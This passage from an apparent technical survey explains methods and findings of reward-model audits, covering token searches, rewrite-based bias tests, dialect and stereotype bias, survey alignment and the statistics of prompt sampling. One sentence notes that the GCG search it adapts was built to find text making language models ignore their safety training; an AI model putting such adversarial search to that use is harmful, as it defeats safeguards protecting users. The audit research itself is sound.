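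A tau of 0.29 is a poor measure of how badly reward models represent human values. EloEverything's users chose to visit the site, no one knows how representative they are, and they had no incentive to answer carefully. They also saw pictures, and the question "Which do you rank higher?" doesn't specify a criterion. Some items' positions are probably noisy because they appeared in few comparisons. The rapper Mac Miller appeared in six, while "Evolution" appeared in 3,195. The comparison between models doesn't have these problems, because every model answered the same question about the same items. Its figure of 0.55 is good evidence that models with high leaderboard scores are not interchangeable, at least for questions of this kind.

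### Searching for longer answers

To find high- and low-scoring answers of more than one token, Christian and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that other researchers had developed to find text that makes a language model ignore its safety training. It starts from a string of fixed length, such as a row of x's. The algorithm uses the gradient of the reward with respect to each token to identify replacements that might raise the score most, tries them, and repeats the process from the new string. To find the lowest-scoring answers, it looks for replacements that lower the score instead.

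GCG checks only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so its result may not be the best. Different starting strings also led to different answers. For "What is the best thing ever?", one search ended at 9.680 with a jumble of friendly phrases about authentic love and beautiful imperfections. Another started from a sentence denying that there is an objectively best thing and ended at 9.336 with an ungrammatical string that still described the question as subjective. Strings of programming terms scored as low as −16.969. As in the one-token search, code scored low for both "best" and "worst", answers emphasizing subjectivity scored high for both, and "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring short answers for both "greatest" and "worst".

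One result suggests that scoring single tokens misses a large effect of formatting. On the original one-word question, GRM-Gemma2-2B gave "LOVE" a score of 4.562 and "miracle", near the end of its published list of top tokens, 3.859. When GCG could use a few tokens, it found "LOVE" between two pairs of asterisks, Markdown's bold formatting, which scored 9.047. The formatting added about 4.5 points, more than six times the gap between "LOVE" and "miracle". Word choice still matters when the format is the same, but formatting could easily have more influence on the score of a full answer.

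### Agency and communion in the same ten models

An auditor who reads the top and bottom of a list is prone to notice the words that support a particular interpretation. In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues instead measured the same ten reward models using two dictionaries that psychologists had already compiled. The Big Two dictionary covers agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships with others ("love", "support", "friendship"). The second edition of the Moral Foundations Dictionary, with 2,040 words, covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It lists words for both virtues and vices, but the study used only the virtues.

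The Big Two dictionary gives many entries as stems, so "achiev" stands for "achieve", "achievement" and so on. Completing the stems automatically would have produced mistakes, such as counting "winter" as a form of "win", so the researchers wrote plausible completions by hand. The paper gives the size of its Big Two list as 263 words, but an appendix describes the set used for the ten models as 162 nouns out of 963 completed words.

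The 54 prompts comprise 27 versions of the positive question and 27 of the negative one. Each version combines one of three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good" for the positive question), one of three endings ("ever", "in the world" and "of all time") and one of three ways of asking for a single word. For each model and prompt, the researchers ranked the words by score and took the median rank of the words in each category. They then compared the Llama-based models with the Gemma-based ones.

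Christian and colleagues found that the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the values in each group are normally distributed, a d of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher group exceeds a random value from the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference is consistent enough to detect, but the groups overlap heavily, which fits with four Llama-based models having put "love" first in 2025. The agency and communion results are probably one finding, because moving one category up in a ranking of agency and communion words pushes the other down.

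On the moral foundations, Llama-based models leaned towards words for authority and Gemma-based models towards words for sanctity, but the results were less clear for the negative prompts. All 54 prompts reword one question or its opposite, so they can't show whether the preference appears when people ask about something else. To look for the cause, the study traced the difference to the base models and trained new reward models.

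### Split words and different vocabularies

Exhaustive token search misses any word that has no single token in the model's vocabulary. The model reads such a word as two or more pieces, and the search scores only the individual pieces. Rarer words are more likely to be split, so the list of candidate words is skewed towards common ones before any reward model scores it.

This is a particular problem when the vocabularies differ. "Sonder" and "felicity" both ranked near the top for GRM-Gemma2-2B, but they drop off its list when Christian and colleagues keep only the tokens that Gemma shares with Llama 3. Their absence from the Llama-based lists is therefore not evidence of how the Llama-based models would score them. Keeping only shared tokens makes the comparison fair but discards much of each vocabulary. In the 2026 study's tables comparing Llama and Gemma language models, the ranking covers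 85,517 shared tokens, about two thirds of Llama 3's vocabulary and one third of Gemma's.

The 2026 survey deals with both problems by giving every model the same whole words, regardless of how many tokens each word is split into. The search is therefore no longer exhaustive, and it loses the chance of finding a surprise such as "sonder". It could also introduce a new difference between models, since a word might be one token for Gemma and three for Llama. Christian and colleagues partly address this by reanalysing the exhaustive data from 2025 using only dictionary words that are single tokens, this time including verbs and adjectives. The families differed in the same direction. The reanalysis covered just two prompts, which they considered too few for statistical tests, but it makes it unlikely that either tokenization or the choice of nouns explains the whole result.

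### From single words to full answers

It is much less clear whether a preference among single words carries over to ordinary responses. Christian and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that single-token answers strongly limit interpretation, and that they hadn't formally tested framing effects or agreement with people on longer sequences found by GCG. In 2026, Christian and colleagues replied that the GCG searches had reproduced the same qualitative patterns and so gave preliminary evidence that the findings generalise. That evidence is weak for comparing models, because the short searches used only GRM-Gemma2-2B and the paper names no other model for the longer ones. The searches can show that this model gives code low scores at any length, but not that Llama-based models give high scores to longer answers about freedom.

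Some of the best-documented biases also can't appear in a one-word answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models, along with new biases related to answer order and the styles of particular language models. Two reward models could rank every token identically and still differ in how much they reward a long answer or one that flatters the user.

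Individual words may also matter in longer text. *Reward Auditor* found that reward models became less confident in their preferences when a response's wording changed but its meaning didn't, and suggests that they may rely more on matching words than on understanding. If so, a preference for words like "freedom" could affect the scores of whole paragraphs. But sensitivity varied a lot between models. Of ten kinds of change to prompts or responses, seven had a statistically significant effect on InternLM2-7B's reward model, and none did on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which is one of the ten models in the token search.

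A direct test would use pairs of full answers matched in length, format and quality, one emphasising independence and the other relationships, and score them with Llama-based and Gemma-based models. For example, a user might ask whether to take a better job in another city or stay near family. If the Llama-based models more often gave the higher score to the answer recommending the job, the one-word result would have predicted a difference in how the two groups score advice that people actually ask for.

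## Testing reward models with altered responses and survey questions

In an altered-pair audit, the auditor takes a full response, changes only one feature, such as its length, confidence or dialect, and compares each reward model's scores for the two versions. Repeating this with many responses shows which models react to the feature, in which direction and how strongly. In a survey audit, the auditor has each model score the answer options of an opinion question, then compares the scores with how different groups of people answered.

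### Two ways to use an altered response

In the simpler design, the auditor alters a response $y$ to get $y'$ and calculates

$$\delta = r(x,y') - r(x,y)$$

The offset $C(x)$ cancels in $\delta$, but $\delta$ still depends on the model's scale, so auditors compare models by how often $\delta$ is positive, or by the average of $\delta$ divided by its standard deviation.

The other design starts with a labelled pair, alters both responses in the same way, and checks whether the model still prefers the better one. This can miss a bias that altering only one response would expose. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points to anything formatted in Markdown. Formatting one response gives a $\delta$ of 2, but formatting both leaves the gap between their scores unchanged, so the model passes. However, altering both can reveal that a model gets worse at telling good responses from bad ones when they have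 headings and bullet points.

Auditors need a standard before they can call a score change a fault. A correct answer to a maths problem is still correct when it's longer, so ranking the longer version below a wrong answer is a mistake. For other labelled pairs, auditors assume that the label still holds after the alteration. When the alteration changes a pronoun or dialect, there is usually no correct choice between the versions. The audit can show which version a model scores higher, but deciding whether that difference is harmful requires a separate argument.

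### Why a rewrite rarely changes only one feature

Changing one word in a sentence can require changing another, which may also affect the score. Ghazaryan and Dönmez took sentences about people's occupations from the WinoGender dataset and changed the pronoun. In 34 of the 240 pairs with "they", the verb also had to change from "was" to "were". When "they" was compared with "she", the models scored these pairs differently from the rest.

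For features such as tone or complexity, auditors usually ask a language model to rewrite the response, and it often tidies up other things too. Comparing existing responses that have the feature with others that don't avoids rewriting, but *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) points out that this also measures the effect of whatever tends to accompany the feature. If negative film reviews contain more typos, a reward model that gives lower scores to text with typos will appear to penalize negativity.

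Their solution is to rewrite twice. Let $y$ be a response with the feature, $y'$ a rewrite that removes it, and $y''$ a rewrite of $y'$ that puts it back. A single rewrite estimates the feature's effect as $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$. RATE uses

$$r(x,y'') - r(x,y')$$

and averages this over many responses. For responses that start without the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. Both texts in the comparison have been through the rewriter, so they should have picked up the same unwanted improvements.

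Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a feature that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite, which began with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly show that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. RATE compares the two rewrites and correctly finds no effect. As the researchers added more typos, the error grew for both the single-rewrite estimate and the simple comparison of averages, but RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

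The proof that RATE is unbiased needs two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must be the same on average in both directions, and their effect on the score must not depend on the feature under test. The first assumption could easily fail when that feature is length. If the rewriter introduces factual errors when it expands an answer but not when it shortens one, long answers would look worse, and rewriting twice wouldn't correct this. The rewriting instruction also determines what the audit measures, since asking for a "more helpful" response can produce a different rewrite from asking for one with "additional relevant information".

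On several high-ranking reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than comparing averages did, and larger estimates of the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias in reward models may come from how auditors measured it. The correction is affordable, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

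### Length, hedging and user agreement in five models

Fein and colleagues tested whether length can override correctness. For each maths problem, they generated a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words), and a longer version of the correct answer (477 words). A model without length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or long.

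All five models had a statistically significant length bias, but not in the same direction. OpenAssistant's older model, based on DeBERTa, was no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was long. Several newer models penalised the long version of the correct answer, sometimes ranking it below a wrong answer. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had selected to remove a preference for length. However, an 8-billion-parameter model produced the long versions in a single rewrite, and any errors it introduced would also look like a penalty for length.

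Skywork's Llama-based model, one of the newer ones, penalised long maths answers, but its scores correlated positively with length (0.27) across the varied responses in RewardBench 2. An auditor who saw only the correlation would have concluded that the model favours long answers.

The results for hedging were more consistent across models. All five scored a wrong answer lower when "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" was added to it, although the hedge should, if anything, improve a wrong answer by warning the reader. When the hedge was added to the correct answer instead, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

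Fein and colleagues also tested sycophancy by adding a suggested answer to the user's question. They used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so preferring a wrong suggestion was clearly a mistake. In a separate test, they attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers and calculated the correlation between the label a model preferred and whether it had picked the correct answer. The table gives the results for each model.

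| Developer and base model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a correct suggestion | Confidence correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% | 0.35 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% | 0.18 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% | 0.07 |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 99.6% | 0.27 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | 0.00 |

The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, Skywork-Reward-V2, but have different base models. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, replacing Llama with Qwen changed the rate of siding with wrong suggestions by 7 percentage points. The rate differed by 27 points between the two models based on Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different developers. For sycophancy, the pipeline therefore seems to have mattered more than the base model. The confidence results suggest the opposite, because both Llama-based models had higher correlations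 than the Qwen model of the same size. With so few models, these patterns are only hypotheses to test in a controlled experiment.

The DeBERTa-based model favored the user's suggestions about equally often whether they were right or wrong. Ai2's model favored almost all correct suggestions, but also most wrong ones. An audit using only correct suggestions would have ranked Ai2's model first.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases. They estimated the direction in a model's internal representation that separates, for example, long answers from short ones, and deleted it before the head computed the score. This reduced the length and hedging biases with little loss of accuracy. Deleting the length direction lowered average RewardBench 2 accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%. It failed for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones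 or caused other problems.

The researchers tested for writing style using existing responses rather than altered ones. For each of ten language models, they measured how probable a response was under that model compared with its typical probability under the others, and correlated this with the reward. The average absolute correlation was only 0.08 to 0.12, although every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models. The analysis pooled scores for 4,800 responses to 2,400 prompts, so some of the correlation could come from differences between prompts rather than from style.

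### Does a preference survive changes in wording?

*Reward Auditor* tests 26 models on altered versions of labelled pairs: 21 that produce a score directly, three generative judges and two DPO models. Five of the alterations add noise to the prompt, such as typos, odd spacing around punctuation, or an irrelevant username or web link. The other five change the responses by replacing words with synonyms, making the text longer, adding Markdown structure, translating it, or both translating and restructuring it.

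For each pair, the audit converts the score gap into the Bradley–Terry probability that the better response wins, and records how far this probability falls after the alteration. The effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls. To test significance, the researchers randomly flip the signs of the changes many times. If the alteration had no systematic effect, rises and falls would be equally likely, so the real average should be similar to the averages after flipping. Because ten tests per model would produce some false alarms, they use a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

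On chat prompts, translation significantly reduced confidence for 22 of the 26 models, and synonyms did so for 20. Added length had a significant effect on only four. An irrelevant web link in the prompt affected half the models, and typos affected 11. Preferences were much more stable for maths and code than for chat and safety.

*Reward Auditor* treats the fall after translation as a serious weakness, but it may not be one. Someone who asks a question in English and gets two answers in another language may find both useless, in which case a smaller gap between their scores would be reasonable. The result for synonyms is better evidence of a fault, provided that the substitutions preserved the meaning.

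The test detects only falls in confidence. Adding Markdown structure increased the confidence of Skywork's Llama-based V2 model, with an effect size of 0.49, but the audit does not count this as a vulnerability. The measure also depends on the original confidence. A model that gives most pairs a probability near 50% has little confidence to lose, so the absence of a significant effect doesn't prove that it is robust.

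Model type predicted the results poorly. Of the two DPO models, tulu-2-dpo-13b had no significant falls, while SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had significant falls for all five changes to the responses, including the largest in the audit for Markdown structure (0.91). Models from the same pipeline also differed. Skywork's V2 model based on Qwen3 8B was sensitive only to synonyms and translation, while the version based on Llama 3.1 8B was also sensitive to usernames, web links and typos in the prompt, and to translation combined with restructuring.

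### African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They compared it with what they call White Mainstream English. They took the 1,843 RewardBench items left after removing those about programming, and converted the prompts and responses into AAL using published rules for grammar and spelling. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" One model scored a refusal higher when the question was in its original form, but scored a response that gave out a PIN higher when the question was in AAL.

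All 17 models were less accurate on the AAL versions. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models. This comparison assumes that the better response is still better after conversion.

The researchers then kept the prompt fixed and changed only the dialect of the response. Every model scored mainstream English higher, with effect sizes of 0.39 to 0.96 for mainstream prompts and 0.34 to 0.85 for AAL prompts. The models therefore rewarded a switch to mainstream English even when the user had written in AAL. It's less clear what they should have rewarded. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English, and they argue that AAL speakers should decide how such systems respond.

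Rule-based conversion makes the results harder to interpret, because reward models may have penalised some responses for looking misspelled or artificial, as in the typo test, rather than for the dialect. In earlier work, speakers who evaluated the spelling rules gave the converted texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

Results from texts that people wrote make this more plausible. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 AAL texts, mostly tweets, against mainstream versions that people had written. Six models significantly preferred the mainstream versions, nine preferred AAL, and two showed no significant preference. The three strongest preferences for AAL came from DPO models. But the texts had no prompts, so the researchers scored them as responses to an empty prompt, which the models don't normally receive. There is strong evidence that the models are less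 accurate on converted text, but only mixed evidence that they generally prefer mainstream text to AAL.

### Stereotypes and pronouns

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models and analysed five closely. One of their datasets, StereoSet, pairs a context such as "My professor is a Hispanic man" with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an irrelevant continuation. The researchers count the anti-stereotypical continuation as better than the stereotypical one. Both make sense, so this is a judgment about which associations a reward model should encourage.

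Skywork's Llama-based model chose the anti-stereotypical continuation in 36% of the pairs about gender, 42% of those about professions, 57% of those about race and 60% of those about religion. Because it favored stereotypes in the first two categories and avoided them in the other two, its overall rate across the 2,123 pairs was 49%, which looks almost neutral.

Of the study's 16 dedicated reward models (those that aren't DPO models), 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred anti-stereotypes. The same was true for occupational stereotypes. For race, seven models preferred the stereotype and seven preferred the anti-stereotype.

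Preferences between "he" and "she" varied much more. In the WinoGender pairs, Skywork's model preferred "she" in 27% of cases, Eurus-RM-7B in 65% and ArmoRM in 51%. Of the 16 dedicated models, six favoured "he", four favoured "she" and six had no clear preference. ArmoRM was almost evenly balanced on these pairs but chose the stereotypical continuation in about two thirds of the gender pairs in StereoSet, so an even split between pronouns doesn't rule out gender bias. The prompt also affected the results, and an explicit instruction to complete the sentence raised Skywork's figure for "she" from 27% to 39%.

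Avoiding stereotypes can come with a weaker preference for relevant text. Four of the five models preferred a coherent stereotypical sentence to an irrelevant one in 87 to 95% of pairs, as they should if relevance matters. InternLM2-7B, the best at avoiding stereotypes, preferred the irrelevant sentence in 56% of pairs. Both of InternLM2-7B's results depend on the prompt, since this is the model that stopped being an outlier when the instruction matched the task.

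Among the 24 models with a RewardBench score, those with higher scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes (a correlation of 0.56) and religious stereotypes (0.52) more, but not gender stereotypes (−0.37, not statistically significant). Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that the correlations for race and religion disappeared among models from the same base-model family. For instance, a higher-ranked Llama-based model was not reliably better at avoiding these stereotypes than a lower-ranked one.

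### Comparing scores with opinion surveys

Survey audits are useful for questions on which people legitimately disagree. Elle used 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans on subjects such as science, politics and relationships. Seven reward models scored each answer option as a response to the question. A softmax function then turned the scores into proportions:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{\,r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\,r(q,c')}}$$

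Elle compared these proportions with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For options with a natural order, such as "a lot", "some" and "none", the comparison uses the Wasserstein distance $W$, which is the amount of probability that must move to make the distributions match, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. With $N$ options, the alignment on one question is $1 - W/(N-1)$, which ranges from 0 (the greatest possible mismatch) to 1 (a perfect match). The questions have no correct answers, and a high value means only that the model's distribution resembles a group's.

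The problem of scale also affects this measure. Suppose 40%, 35% and 25% of a group choose three ordered options, and a reward model scores them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The softmax gives 37%, 33% and 30%, and the alignment is 0.96. If another model's scores are 6, 4 and 2, the proportions become 87%, 12% and 2%, and the alignment falls to 0.65. The two models rank the options identically, and best-of-N sampling would return the same answer with either.

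In a second dataset, built from conversations between people and language models, overall alignment ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for OpenAssistant's 7-billion-parameter Pythia model. Elle found that this value varied much more by model than by demographic group. Some of the range may reflect how widely each model's scores are spread rather than whose opinions it scores highly.

Elle puts more weight on the order of the groups, which was similar across models. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67. It was highest for income groups (0.91) and almost zero for citizenship (0.05). The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and poorly with those at the political extremes.

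Elle argues that groups would have similar average ranks if the models' preferences were independent. But the ranks could differ even then, because some groups are more divided than others. A group whose answers are spread evenly will be close to any fairly flat distribution, including one from a model with random scores, while a group that mostly agrees will be far from it. This could explain some of the low alignment with people at the political extremes. Each group's alignment with a uniform distribution over the options would give a baseline, and only differences from that baseline would be evidence of shared opinions.

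Elle also tried to steer the models by adding a description of a person to the prompt, asking for an answer from that person's point of view, or including a survey question about the person's background and its answer. The effects were small, from 0.06 to 0.15, and the original prompt often gave better alignment with the target group. A developer can't assume that a reward model will adopt a group's views because the prompt mentions the group.

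*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also examines fairness between groups. It audits reward models across nine sensitive attributes and proposes a way to repair the models.

### Which findings recur across models

The audits differ so much in method that they rarely test the same claim twice.

| Audit | Models | Stimuli | Outcome measure | Main finding | What it cannot show |
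|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues | Several from RewardBench | Responses rewritten twice | Average score change | Length effects are smaller than simple comparisons suggest | Effects of features that a rewriter changes differently in each direction |
| Fein and colleagues | 5 | Answers with added length, hedging or user suggestions | Accuracy and share of choices | All five prefer confident wrong answers to hedged ones | Whether this holds where no answer is verifiable |
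| *Reward Auditor* | 26 | Labelled pairs with ten alterations | Fall in confidence | Synonyms and translation weaken most models' preferences | Whether a feature earns reward by itself |
| Mire and colleagues | 17 | RewardBench items converted to AAL, and human-written pairs | Accuracy and standardised score difference | Accuracy is lower on converted text | Whether models penalise dialect or unnatural text |
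| Ghazaryan and Dönmez | 27, five in depth | Stereotypes, pronouns and labelled moral choices | Accuracy and log-odds of a choice | Most dedicated models prefer gender stereotypes | Bias in long answers to ordinary requests |
| Elle | 7 | Survey questions and stereotype tests | Distance from groups' answers | Models order demographic groups similarly | Whether models share opinions or groups differ in how divided they are |

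Four patterns each appeared in most or all of the models tested: a preference for confident wrong answers, sensitivity to synonyms, lower accuracy on converted AAL and a preference for gender stereotypes. These are the best candidates for general properties of open reward models, but the results from different models are not independent confirmations. INF-ORM-70B, for example, was trained on a dataset derived from Skywork's.

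Other results vary too much between checkpoints for one model to represent the others. These include whether a model rewards or penalises length, whether it prefers "he" or "she", and how often it favours agreeing with a mistaken user. Results on stereotypes in question answering also vary. When Elle used questions that sometimes lacked the information needed to answer them, Beaver never chose the option saying that the answer was unknown, while the smaller Pythia model usually did.

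Four of the audits include Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, which was designed to correct several biases in the earlier FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. Reber and colleagues found that it had improved less on length than simple comparisons suggested, and that it may have started to penalise complexity. In *Reward Auditor*, typos in the prompt reduced its confidence more than the earlier model's (effect sizes of 0.39 against 0.20), and so did translation (0.74 against 0.55). On human-written dialect pairs, it also preferred mainstream English more strongly than the earlier model did (0.25 against 0.05). Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that it was among the strongest models at avoiding stereotypes, but did not prefer a coherent stereotypical sentence to an irrelevant one.

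## Choosing prompts and generalising beyond them

The audits described so far gave reward models very different prompts, including maths problems, survey questions and a single question reworded 54 times. Whether a result carries over to other prompts depends on how the auditor chose the ones tested.

### What a prompt suite stands for

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The test average then estimates the population average, and the standard error measures how far apart the two are likely to be. This helps only if the auditor can say which population the questions were drawn from.

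The 2026 word audit by Christian and colleagues used 27 wordings of one question and 27 of the opposite question, so it covers a very narrow population of prompts. For a claim about value-laden questions in general, those prompts are closer to a sample of two questions than of 54.

RewardBench 2 is much broader. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from real users who agreed to share their conversations through the WildChat project. It still isn't a random sample of what people ask, because Malik and colleagues filtered the prompts for quality and topic and added artificial constraints to some, such as "Answer without the letter u". The overall score also gives six domains equal weight, so each of the 160 instruction-following prompts counts about three times as much as each of the 495 prompts that test whether a response stays on topic.

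Other auditors take questions from public tests, which come with answers. Fein and colleagues used four, including GSM8K (school maths) and MMLU (academic multiple-choice questions). Such questions may have been in the training data of some models but not others, which could create a difference that wouldn't exist on new prompts. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against twenty widely used tests to rule out overlap. They also found a hint that developers had tuned their models to the original RewardBench, since scores on the old and new versions were less correlated for other developers' models than for models Malik and colleagues had trained. Leading models score at least 20 points lower on the new version, but this alone isn't evidence of tuning, because each prompt now has four responses, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%.

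Changing the population of prompts can change the finding. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports tests of how Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B reacts to seven formatting features. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, the model favoured only bold text. On 64 prompts asking for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. An auditor who used only the broad mixture would have concluded that the model has no preference for lists.

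### Why the source of the responses matters

A prompt suite also includes a sample of responses. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected responses from 20 language models and produced some of the wrong ones deliberately, for instance by instructing a model to make subtle factual errors. A reward model might be better at spotting these planted errors than the ones language models make without being told to. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also differ in which language models' styles they score highly. Two reward models could therefore swap places in a ranking if the auditor generated the responses with a different language model.

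The right source of responses depends on the claim the auditor wants to make. To find out which reward model works better for best-of-N sampling with a particular policy, the auditor should sample responses from that policy. A claim about reward models in general needs responses from many language models. Exhaustive token search avoids this choice for one-token responses because it scores all of them, but its prompts are still only a sample.

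### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psycholinguists have argued about a version of this problem for decades. Coleman raised it in 1964, according to the blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, and Herbert Clark named it in his 1973 paper "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy".

Suppose 500 people rate how pleasant 20 animal words and 20 tool words are, and the animal words average 0.3 points higher. If most raters show this difference, it will be highly significant in a test that treats the raters as a random sample. But if the words' average ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point within each category, the difference between two random sets of 20 words has a standard error of $\sqrt{1/20 + 1/20}$, or 0.32, even if each word is measured perfectly. Another 40 words could easily reverse the result. More raters wouldn't help, because they would only make the measurements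 of the same 40 words more precise.

Forster and Dickinson used simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) to check how often statistical tests report effects that don't exist. In extreme cases, tests that treated only the people or only the words as a sample produced at least ten times the intended rate of false alarms. Tests that treat both as samples can miss real effects when the words vary little.

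In an audit, reward models take the place of the raters and prompts take the place of the words. An audit of 100 reward models on one prompt still has a sample of one prompt. There is an important difference from the word example, though, because every reward model gets the same prompts. Let $s_{mp}$ be 1 if model $m$ chooses correctly on prompt $p$ and 0 if it doesn't, and split it into

$$s_{mp} = \mu + a_m + b_p + c_{mp}$$

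where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how much better than average the model is, $b_p$ is how easy the prompt is, and $c_{mp}$ is whatever remains. Subtracting one model's results from another's cancels $b_p$, so it doesn't matter if the suite happens to contain easy prompts. It does matter if the suite happens to contain prompts that suit one of the models, because $c_{mp}$ doesn't cancel.

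Treating prompts as a random sample means treating the $c_{mp}$ as random draws too, and including their variation in the standard error. Allowing for differences in $b_p$ alone isn't enough. The word audit instead used fixed effects for prompt variation, which makes sense for 27 wordings that the researchers built from a short list of options. Its significance tests therefore apply only to those wordings, and any wider claim needs a separate argument.

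None of this matters for a claim that covers only the prompts in the suite. (Whether the reward models are themselves a sample is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Miller's formulas show how much it helps to give both models the same prompts. RewardBench 2 has 475 prompts on factuality. For a reward model that gets 75% of them right, the standard error is

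$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{475}} \approx 0.020$$

or 2.0 percentage points. If two such models had separate sets of 475 prompts, the standard error of the difference between them would be $\sqrt{2.0^2 + 2.0^2}$, or 2.8 points. If they share the same prompts, it is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' correctness across prompts. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 2.0 points. A gap of 5 points would then be 2.5 standard errors, which is significant at the usual 5% level. The unpaired calculation would make it 1.8 standard errors, which is not.

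Counting the prompts that exactly one model gets right leads to the same conclusion, since only those prompts contribute to the gap between the models. With a correlation of 0.5, there are about 89 such prompts out of 475. If the models' results were independent, there would be about 178, and the measured gap would be noisier.

Published leaderboards usually give each model's accuracy but not the correlation between models' results on the same prompts, which makes small gaps hard to interpret. For example, Malik and colleagues report factuality scores of 73.7% for Skywork's original Gemma-based model and 76.7% for v0.2. At a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.9 to 6.9 points. The improvement would be statistically significant only if the correlation exceeded about 0.7. A correlation that high is plausible for two versions of one model, but checking it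 requires the results for each prompt.

Under the same assumptions, an auditor with 475 prompts would detect a true gap of 5.6 points 80% of the time. Detecting a 3-point gap as reliably would take about 1,600 prompts. On the 160 instruction-following prompts, where many leading models score around 42%, the gap would have to be about 11 points to be detected as often.

Scoring the same responses again doesn't reduce the error, because a reward model gives nearly identical scores each time. Sampling several responses to each prompt can reduce it, but only to a limit. In Miller's example for language models, going from one answer per question to two cuts the variance by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

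### Related prompts and repeated tests

The calculations above assume that the prompts are independent, but five wordings of one question are not five independent prompts. If every question has $m$ wordings, and results on two wordings of the same question have a correlation of $r$, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Suppose the 475 prompts were 95 questions with five wordings each, and $r$ was 0.6. The standard error would be multiplied by 1.84, rising from 2.0 points to 3.7, and a gap of 5 points would no longer be significant.

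Miller gives a more general formula that handles groups of unequal size, and applies it to results from Anthropic's models. In DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The test's 9,622 questions were therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. In a multilingual maths test with ten versions of each question, the standard error became 1.88 times as large. In another reading test it rose by only 10%, so an auditor has to measure the effect of grouping in each suite.

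Auditors who estimate uncertainty by resampling their data need to keep related prompts together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for example, resamples whole questions along with all their paraphrases. The Python library *evalci* (2026) supports paired and grouped comparisons and corrections for multiple tests.

Those corrections matter because audits often run many tests. If an auditor runs 40 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps that chance below 5%. Christian and colleagues used a threshold of 0.00125 in the word audit, which corresponds to 40 tests at the 5% level. One of their comparisons, on fairness words in the negative prompts, was not significant at that threshold.

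A stricter threshold makes real differences harder to find. In the factuality example, the smallest gap that an auditor could detect 80% of the time would rise from 5.6 to 8.1 points. The correction also covers only the tests that the auditor counts. If an auditor tries several wordings and reports only the one with the clearest result, dividing the threshold by 40 won't account for the unreported wordings.

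### Choosing responses on which reward models disagree

When someone has to judge the responses, random sampling wastes much of their effort, because two good reward models will agree on most of them. The Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition (PMDC) looks for disagreements first and sends only those to a judge. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* uses it to rank ten reward models.

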